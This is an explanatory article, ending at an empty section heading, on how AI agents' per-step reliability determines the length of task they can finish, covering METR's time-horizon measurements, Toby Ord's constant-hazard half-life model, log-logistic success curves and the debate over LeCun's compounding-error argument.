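# Constant-hazard models of AI agents: how per-step reliability sets the length of task an agent can finish

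## Task length, success rates and the hazard of failure

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many actions without a person directing each one. Agents finish short tasks more often than long ones. One explanation, used in constant-hazard models, is that an agent runs the same small risk of ruining its work in every stretch of a task, and a longer task has more stretches. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this explanation in 2025, using measurements by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

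An agent is less likely to finish a longer task, even if no part of it is harder, because it has to avoid a fatal mistake for longer. Saying that an agent "can do" a day's work leaves out how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent finishes a one-day programming task in half of its attempts, and suppose a second day of work is exactly like the first and goes well or badly independently of it. Both days then go well in only a quarter of attempts. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time on one day would get through two days 81% of the time and ten days 35% of the time.

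The second day of a real project also seldom repeats the first. The questions and answers accompanying METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such work might grow riskier as it goes on, because early mistakes cause trouble later. It might also grow safer, since an agent that has got through the first day has probably understood the problem. The simple multiplication above assumes that the risk stays constant.

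### How METR measures a time horizon

The standard data on this question come from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who set out to express what an agent can do in units of human working time. They assembled 170 tasks from three suites:

- HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks, which take a skilled person anything from one minute to 30 hours.
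- RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours.
- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks of between one and 30 seconds, short enough to register the abilities of models from before 2023.

Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run up to 30 times faster.

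To get these times, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than the ordinary mean does. METR puts the effect of this choice at about 25%. The calculation excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Where there was no usable timing, METR used an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the human times in METR's later, larger suite are such estimates, and that a task typically had about four human attempts.

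"Task length" here always means this human time, which depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a small set of real issues from METR's own code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project.

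The agents then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR has more recently used six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. The calculation does not include the time the agent takes.

From these results METR estimates a success curve for each agent, meaning the probability that the agent completes a task, plotted against task length. Its method is logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which gives the formula

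p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task length and p(t) the chance of success. The number h sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the curve is a falling S, and statisticians call it log-logistic. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which success is four times as likely as failure, which means solving (h/t)^β = 4. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86, and it would give an agent with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes an 80% horizon of 22.

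The formula comes from the theory of educational testing, where a similar curve relates a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly to the question's difficulty. In place of difficulty, METR uses the time a human takes to complete the task. This approach does not depend on a theory of how agents fail, and other curves are possible.

The same formula can also give a 99% horizon, which at a β of 0.86 would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. METR declines to publish such figures. In a post on the limits of its method, it estimates that measuring them would take some 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would level off at 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The 80% horizon is less fragile, but it too is calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. Because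 the formula has only two adjustable numbers, an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a *lower* 80% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon without relying on the log-logistic formula. Their success curve is the expected success rate over all tasks of human time t in a specified population of tasks, and the horizon at any chosen percentage is the task length at which the curve crosses that percentage. A horizon therefore depends on both the agent and the population of tasks, and it can be very different for other kinds of work. The success rate is an average over tasks as well as over runs, so a rate of 50% at two hours need not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task.

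### What a time horizon does not measure

The five hours in "a five-hour time horizon" refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent could also run for days without finishing anything, which would not lengthen its time horizon.

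An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours fails half the time on five-hour tasks, so a manager can't safely hand it every task shorter than that. METR notes that some work, where errors are serious and hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The shape of the success curve matters in practice partly because two agents with the same 50% horizon could differ greatly in how often they fail a ten-minute task.

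### The trend since 2019

The first version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from March 2025, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. The later version adds OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (roughly seven months) across the whole period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

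Newer models soon outran that pace, and measurements of them became less precise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, which raised the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). That month Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The larger suite was soon inadequate too, because an agent that solves nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

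The horizon grew from 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. That is nearly four doublings, or about one every three months. At the old seven-month pace, the horizon would have reached less than three hours. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged the suite in between and the interval around the 12-hour estimate is wide, but even the lower end of that interval implies a doubling every four and a half months. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks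 and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

The pace of growth is better established than any one horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for agents, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises the estimated horizons of all agents but barely changes the growth rate. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

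### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

The trend shows how far the success curve has moved to the right, but not why the curve slopes down. The terms for explaining the slope come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last.

Radioactive decay is the simplest case. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so of a thousand atoms, about 500 remain after eight days, 250 after sixteen and 125 after twenty-four. A plot of the fraction remaining against time is a survival curve, usually written S(t). The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of time, given survival so far, divided by the length of that stretch. In symbols it is −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which the curve is falling divided by its current height.

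The hazard rate of iodine-131 never changes. An atom that has lasted a month and one that formed this morning each have about an 8.3% chance of decaying within the next day. A constant hazard rate λ always produces an exponential survival curve, S(t) = e^(−λt), with a half-life of ln(2)/λ, or about 0.693/λ. However long an atom has already lasted, it has an even chance of lasting another half-life.

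The hazard rate of most manufactured things changes with age. A car tyre wears out, so its hazard rate rises, and it is much more likely to fail in its sixtieth month than in its first. Some electronic devices fail mostly when new, so their hazard rate falls. A unit with a bad solder joint fails within weeks, and one that has run for a year probably has no such defect.

The answer to the two-day puzzle depends on which of these patterns holds. Suppose three processes each have a 50% chance of surviving the first day. With a constant hazard, a survivor has a 50% chance of surviving the second day too, so the chance of surviving both is 25%. If the process wears out, and a survivor's chance on the second day falls to, say, 25%, the chance of surviving both is 12.5%. If it fails mostly when new, and a survivor's chance on the second day rises to 75%, the chance of surviving both is 37.5%. Distinguishing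 the three patterns requires success rates at several task lengths, because one point on the survival curve can fit all of them.

For agents, task length in human time replaces the age of the atom. The hazard rate is then the risk of failure per hour of human work, however fast the agent works. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 12 hours would have about a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour of human work a task contains.

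Reading an agent's success curve as a survival curve requires two assumptions that measuring radioactive decay does not. A physicist counts the same sample of atoms on day eight and again on day sixteen. METR records only whether each run succeeded at the end, and compares results on a set of one-hour tasks with results on a different set of two-hour tasks. The first assumption is that a two-hour task is, for the agent, a one-hour task followed by another hour of much the same kind. The second is that failure happens at a particular moment and is permanent, although an agent may make a mistake in the first hour and repair it in the second. If both assumptions hold and the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, as Ord proposed.

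## The constant-hazard model and its predictions

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes each agent with a single curve. If an agent has a half-life h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the exponential curve e^(−λt), written with the half-life in place of the hazard rate λ.

### Two derivations

In the first derivation, a task of t minutes consists of t/d equal steps of d minutes each. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, and completes the task only if it gets all of them right. Its chance of success is then p^(t/d). Let h be the task length at which this chance is one half, so that p^(h/d) = 1/2. Raising both sides to the power t/h gives p^(t/d) = 2^(−t/h), which is Ord's curve.

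An agent with a half-life of two hours gets 94.4% of its ten-minute steps right or, equivalently, 99.42% of its one-minute steps. Both figures give the same curve, so the curve is no reason to prefer one step length over the other.

Real tasks do not come in equal steps, so Ord offers a second rationale, which requires only that the agent's chance of success not depend on how the task is divided. The agent's chance of getting through a stretch of work must equal its chance of getting through any set of shorter stretches that add up to the same length. One 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, and a 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks all carry the same risk of failure. In symbols, S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any two lengths a and b.

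Only an exponential curve meets this condition. Since S(h) = 1/2 and a stretch of length h consists of two stretches of length h/2, S(h/2)² = 1/2, so S(h/2) is 2^(−1/2), or about 71%. By the same reasoning, a stretch of length h/n has a success rate of 2^(−1/n), and m such stretches in a row have a success rate of 2^(−m/n). This fixes the curve at every rational multiple of h. Because a longer task is never easier than a shorter one, these values also determine the curve between those points, so S(t) is again 2^(−t/h).

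METR's log-logistic curve does not meet Ord's condition. On that curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a steepness β of 0.86 has an 82% chance of completing a ten-minute task. It therefore has a 31% chance of completing six of them in a row, compared with 50% for a single one-hour task. Both figures could be correct. Hour-long tasks may be less risky per minute than ten-minute ones, or an agent that has made a good start on a task may be likely to continue well. Ord's condition excludes both possibilities. It also implies that the chance of getting everything right is the same for a thousand separate one-hour problems as for one coherent thousand-hour project, although METR distinguishes between the two.

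### The assumptions behind the curve

The model rests on five assumptions, any of which could fail while the others hold.

The constant-hazard model assumes that every step is necessary. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts if it needs all ten, but in 74% if any nine are enough. Some of METR's tasks probably don't require every step. On a task with a graded score, for example, an agent that misses one way of speeding up a program may find another and still reach the pass mark.

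The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If every mistake in the same ten steps came from misreading the instructions, the agent would get either all ten right or all ten wrong. It would then succeed in 90% of attempts, and would do so with a hundred steps as well. Real errors presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. The more they cluster in the same runs, the more multiplying the per-step reliabilities overstates the difficulty of long tasks.

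The model assumes that the rate of failure is constant, both within a task and from one task to another. An agent that chose a hopeless plan at the start of 5% of runs, however long the task, would break this assumption. It could not succeed 99% of the time, however short the task, even if its risk were constant after the first minute. Kwa and colleagues attributed six of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 to poor planning or a poor choice of tools, which need not become more likely with every minute of work. They attributed another 16 to giving up too early. Ord notes that some tasks are probably riskier per minute than others. The average success rate across a suite of tasks would then fall more slowly than an exponential curve, even if the hazard were constant within each task.

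The simplest version of the model also assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If an agent immediately repairs half of its errors, its hazard rate halves and its half-life doubles, but the curve is still exponential. The shape of the curve changes only if the chance of repair depends on the length of the task or on how far the agent has got. A long task might give the agent more time to discover an early mistake, or the later work might make the mistake harder to find.

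Finally, the model measures task length in human minutes, so each minute must carry roughly the same risk for the agent. Ord points out exceptions in both directions: AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve very quickly, and rapidly finish rote mathematics that would take a person an extremely long time. METR's own task suite contains a less obvious exception. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a two-hour half-life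 should fail 1.1% of two-minute tasks and 16% of thirty-minute tasks, which is hard to reconcile with difficulty that hardly changes between those lengths.

Errors in measuring human time matter less if they are the same proportion for every task. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR's figure, every horizon is also 40% longer, and the shape of the curve does not change. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A bias that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the curve's shape. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures imply, and the true success curve would fall more gently than the measured one.

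### One agent, from ten minutes to eight hours

If the assumptions hold, the half-life alone determines an agent's chance of finishing a task of any given length. The table shows what a half-life of two hours implies. For comparison, METR estimates the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Task length (human time) | Chance of success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
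| 10 minutes | 94.4% | 1.06 |
| 30 minutes | 84.1% | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 70.7% | 1.4 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 2 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 4 |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | 16 |

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord offers this as a rule of thumb that can be used even when the half-life is unknown.

Eight hours of work could be a single task or 48 unrelated ten-minute tasks. The chance that the agent gets all of it right is 6.25% in both cases. But with the short tasks, a manager can expect about 45 good results and three failures to redo, while the single long task fails 15 times out of 16.

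The exponential is also the only memoryless survival curve, meaning that an agent's risk of failure does not depend on how long it has already lasted. At the start of an eight-hour task, the agent in the table has a 6.25% chance of success. If it works for six hours without a fatal mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing the remaining two, the same as on a fresh two-hour task. Ord remarks that this would be surprising in an agent that reasons. The model holds only if what the agent learns during the task and the problems caused by its early mistakes either don't affect its risk or cancel out.

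Until somebody checks its work, an agent still working after six hours has the same 6.25% chance of finishing correctly as it had at the start. Memorylessness would put the chance at 50% only if we knew that the agent had made no fatal error so far. A physicist can detect which atoms have decayed, but a fatal bug may go unnoticed until the end, and an agent that ruined its task in the first hour may keep working just like one that did not.

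### Horizons at higher success rates

The curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate. Let p and q now stand for success rates on whole tasks. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to p and solving for t gives t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). Dividing this by the same expression for q cancels the half-life h, so the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | With a two-hour half-life |
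|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 (about 1/3) | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 (about 1/7) | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/69) | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/693) | 10 seconds |

The first row is easy to check by hand, because three stretches at 80% each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or just over half. Beyond 99%, each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten, because the chance of failure is almost proportional to task length when failures are rare.

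Ord compared the predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, 0.32, with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He gives these as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, and he considered the difference to be within the noise. Kwa and colleagues later reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is also a larger gap than the factor of three he predicted. The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the log-logistic curve with a β of 0.86 gives a 99% horizon of about 35 seconds, a third of what the constant-hazard model predicts.

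### How far high reliability lags behind

A 99% horizon of under two minutes may be too short for work that has to be right, but horizons have been growing exponentially. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and growing by a factor of 69 takes 6.1 doublings. If both horizons keep doubling at the same pace, the 99% horizon will reach any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does.

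| Success rate | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 7 months | Lag if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

Ord used the seven-month doubling time and rounded the lags to one, two, four and six years, with each further nine adding two years. The last column uses the more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues, at which each further nine adds only one year.

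Under the model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Agents would reach a 99% horizon of 12 hours around December 2027 at the faster pace, or around September 2029 at the older one. The shape of the success curve affects these dates less than it affects the horizons. The log-logistic curve makes the 99% horizon a third as long, but at 3.6 months per doubling that delays the date by only about six months. The dates depend much more on whether horizons at all success rates grow at the same pace. METR expects them to, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar, but it has not measured the trend at 99%.

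By the same arithmetic, each doubling of the half-life should raise the success rate on a task of fixed length to the square root of its previous value. On an eight-hour task, an agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds 6% of the time. With each further doubling, its successors would succeed 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92% of the time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the rise from 6% to 84% would take less than 15 months. Someone who tested agents only on that task would see near-total failure, then a sudden improvement, then slow progress towards 100%, even though the hazard rate had been falling steadily.

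Ord also used the model to explain why METR found almost the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, every horizon doubles every seven months. The version of the essay on Ord's website claims more generally that, whatever the shape of the survival curve, dividing the hazard rate by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by that factor, and that nothing else would lengthen them all by the same factor.

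Halving the hazard doubles every horizon if the hazard is constant, but not if it has another shape. Halving the hazard everywhere replaces each success rate with its square root, so the new 50% horizon is the length at which the agent used to succeed 25% of the time. On an exponential curve, that length is twice the old 50% horizon. On a log-logistic curve with a β of 0.86, it is 3.6 times the old 50% horizon, while the 99% horizon grows only 2.3 times. All horizons grow by the same factor when the curve stretches sideways and keeps its shape, which a curve of any shape can do. The matching doubling times therefore fit METR's curve with an unchanging β as well as they fit Ord's model.

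### What Ord claimed

Ord suggested that something like a constant failure rate was "roughly true or stochastically true" for agents, and that it could serve as a baseline. If an agent departed from the exponential curve, the direction of the departure would show whether its hazard was rising or falling during a task, and perhaps what it was doing wrong or right.

Ord's case for a constant hazard rate rested partly on simplicity, since the exponential curve has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. He drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents, and they fitted some agents better than METR's curves and others worse. He thought the fit was about equally good overall. He preferred the exponential because any other curve would imply that the hazard rate changes systematically, and he saw too little evidence for that. He ran no formal statistical comparison but asked for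 one. After Gus Hamilton made such a comparison, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and concluded that the hazard probably falls during a task.

Ord also limited the original claim to METR's tasks and said it was unknown whether the model applied elsewhere. Software scores all of those tasks, which suits the way developers train agents. The tasks don't require agents to deal with other agents, and they set only loose limits on resources.

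His boldest inference was about why agents fail. He took the exponential fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sequential steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that the agents of the time were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The fit alone cannot support the last claim, because success rates don't show how many errors an agent repairs. An agent that makes one serious error in every ten hours of human work and doesn't repair it has the same success curve as one that makes ten and promptly repairs nine.

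Reading the records of individual runs can help separate making fewer errors from repairing more of them. Kwa and colleagues found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model. The samples are small, and o1 was failing on harder tasks. Still, the researchers count a greater ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons that time horizons have grown, so the hazard rate may have fallen partly because agents repair more of their errors, and not only because they make fewer.

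## How small gains in per-step reliability lengthen tasks

Ord's curve takes an agent's half-life as given, but the half-life follows from the agent's per-step reliability p, the chance that it gets a single step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out the connection in Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Like Ord's first derivation, the proposition assumes that p is constant and that errors are independent and never repaired. They make these assumptions only for illustration, since p gradually falls over the course of a task in their experiments.

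### From reliability to length

An agent completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, ln(s) is −0.693. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is about −(1 − p). For example, ln(0.99) is −0.01005. The 50% horizon is therefore about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, where 1 − p is the per-step error rate.

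| Per-step reliability | Errors | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | 99% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 1 in 200 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

If each step takes a human ten minutes, an agent that gets 94.4% of its steps right has a 50% horizon of 12 steps, or two hours, the same half-life as in the earlier examples.

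Halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish, whatever the starting rate. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% takes the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.95% takes the horizon from 693 to 1,386. The rule is slightly less accurate when errors are common, so going from 80% to 90% multiplies the horizon by 2.1.

A gain in per-step reliability adds more steps to the horizon when the agent is already more reliable. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds 35. Sinha and colleagues differentiate the horizon formula to show that, near p = 1, a small gain in reliability lengthens the horizon by about 0.69/(1 − p)² times the gain. The same small gain therefore adds about a hundred times as many steps at 99% as at 90%.

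### Errors compound, and so do gains

Two years before Sinha and colleagues published their paper, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, had used the same formula to argue that language models were a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. At an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would be wrong after 69 tokens, or about 50 words.

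Sinha and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson. If a small error rate is so damaging over a long task, a small reduction in it must be very valuable, even though scores on short tasks will hardly improve. Three agents with error rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per step would score 90.4%, 99.0% and 99.9% on a benchmark of ten-step tasks, so progress would seem to be slowing. But their 50% horizons would be 69, 693 and 6,931 steps.

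Which of these measures matters depends on how people use the agent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers. One has to check an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of error. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between good agents, because none can be right more than 100% of the time, but the second will keep noticing a difference as long as error rates keep falling.

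The conclusions of LeCun and of Sinha and colleagues are both mathematically correct. The chance of success goes to zero if p stays fixed below 1 while the task grows, and it goes to one if p approaches 1 while the task's length stays fixed. An agent that makes one error in a million steps would complete a task of 100,000 steps about 90% of the time, but would almost never complete one of 100 million steps.

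The practical disagreement is about whether the error rate can keep falling. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller but held that it cannot eliminate the problem. That claim is true, but much weaker than saying the models are "doomed". An error rate that never reaches zero can still halve repeatedly, and ten halvings lengthen the horizon about a thousandfold. A commenter quoted in the forum essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* sided with LeCun, arguing that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but "merely doubles" the length of coherent text.

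METR's data suggest that developers have repeatedly halved the error rate. The 50% horizon doubled more than 14 times in the seven years between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the constant-hazard model is roughly right, the error rate per minute of human work halved as many times. Training models to reason before they answer and giving them tools may count as a redesign, but the models still wrote one token after another, which is the feature LeCun blamed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate through training compute alone takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

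### Whether one wrong token is a failed step

LeCun's argument also needs a wrong token to be fatal, and most of his critics have attacked it there.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, formalize the compounding argument by assuming a single correct response, so (1 − e)^n is the chance of reproducing it token for token. This assumption suits long multiplication better than programming because, as Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, programs with different variable names, layouts or even algorithms can all meet the same specification. LeCun's definition allows for multiple correct answers, since it counts as errors only the tokens that leave the set of correct answers. His e is therefore smaller, perhaps far smaller, than the rate at which a model's tokens differ from those of a reference text, and ordinary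 measures of prediction error do not reveal it.

Some tokens also matter much more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and context make easy to predict. The chance of a correct text is then

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. They cite measurements suggesting that 5% to 10% of tokens are key. If the share is 9%, key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the others never do, the half-life is about 770 tokens instead of 69.

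If k is a fixed share of n, this changes only the scale of the curve, which is still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore add the hypothesis that longer texts have proportionately fewer key tokens. If k is the square root of n and 1% of key tokens go wrong, the half-life is about 4,800 tokens, and halving the error rate quadruples it to about 19,000. If k stopped growing altogether, extra length would not lower the chance of success. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 9% figure is also the share of tokens in natural text that depend on distant context, not the share where a mistake would be fatal. For example, a digit in a sum may depend only on the line above it, but getting it wrong can still ruin the answer.

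The remaining objection is that models can correct themselves. The writer Gwern replied to LeCun that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". When Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun answered that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but on only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. His answer gives a reason to expect more errors on unfamiliar questions, but not to expect errors to build up exponentially over a long answer.

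How much self-correction helps depends on when it can happen. Immediately repairing a fixed share of errors only lengthens the half-life. If a model can recover at any later point, its probability of being on course can level off instead of falling towards zero. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a two-state model, in which each token has some chance of moving the text off course or back on. If those chances are 1% and 10%, the probability of being on course settles at 10/11, or about 91%, as the text gets longer.

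Agents on long tasks often seem to fit LeCun's assumption better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on these tasks because they rarely catch or reverse early mistakes. A model that corrects an arithmetic error two lines later may never revisit a wrong decision about what the user wanted.

The formula is better justified for steps than for tokens. If a step is a piece of work that takes hundreds of tokens, p is the chance that the whole piece comes out right, allowing for harmless variations and for mistakes the agent fixes within the step. An agent can therefore have high per-step reliability even if it often writes tokens it later has to correct.

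### The reliability needed to keep doubling

Suppose the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles every period, so that after t periods it is 2^t steps. The agent must then satisfy p^(2^t) = 1/2. Taking the 2^t-th root of both sides gives the reliability it needs, a result that Sinha and colleagues also derive:

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

| Periods (t) | 50% horizon (steps) | Reliability needed | Gain over the previous period (percentage points) |
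|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 | 70.71% | 20.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 84.09% | 13.38 |
| 3 | 8 | 91.70% | 7.61 |
| 4 | 16 | 95.76% | 4.06 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.86% | 2.10 |
| 6 | 64 | 98.92% | 1.07 |
| 7 | 128 | 99.46% | 0.54 |
| 8 | 256 | 99.73% | 0.27 |

Each gain in reliability is soon about half the previous one, while the horizon keeps doubling every period. If a period is seven months, the last two rows cover the 14 months after the 64-step agent. In that time, reliability rises by 0.8 percentage points and the horizon quadruples. A test of single steps would need roughly 4,000 questions to reliably distinguish 99.46% from 99.73%, even though the second agent can finish tasks twice as long.

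The table gives the reliability that agents would need for the horizon to double at a steady pace, but it does not explain why the horizon should do so. It shows that shrinking gains on short tasks are compatible with exponential growth in length, but they are also compatible with a real slowdown. If an agent's reliability rose from 98.92% to 99.2% and then to 99.3%, its gains would also shrink, but its horizon would go from 64 steps to 86 and then only to 99.

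### Where the arithmetic misleads

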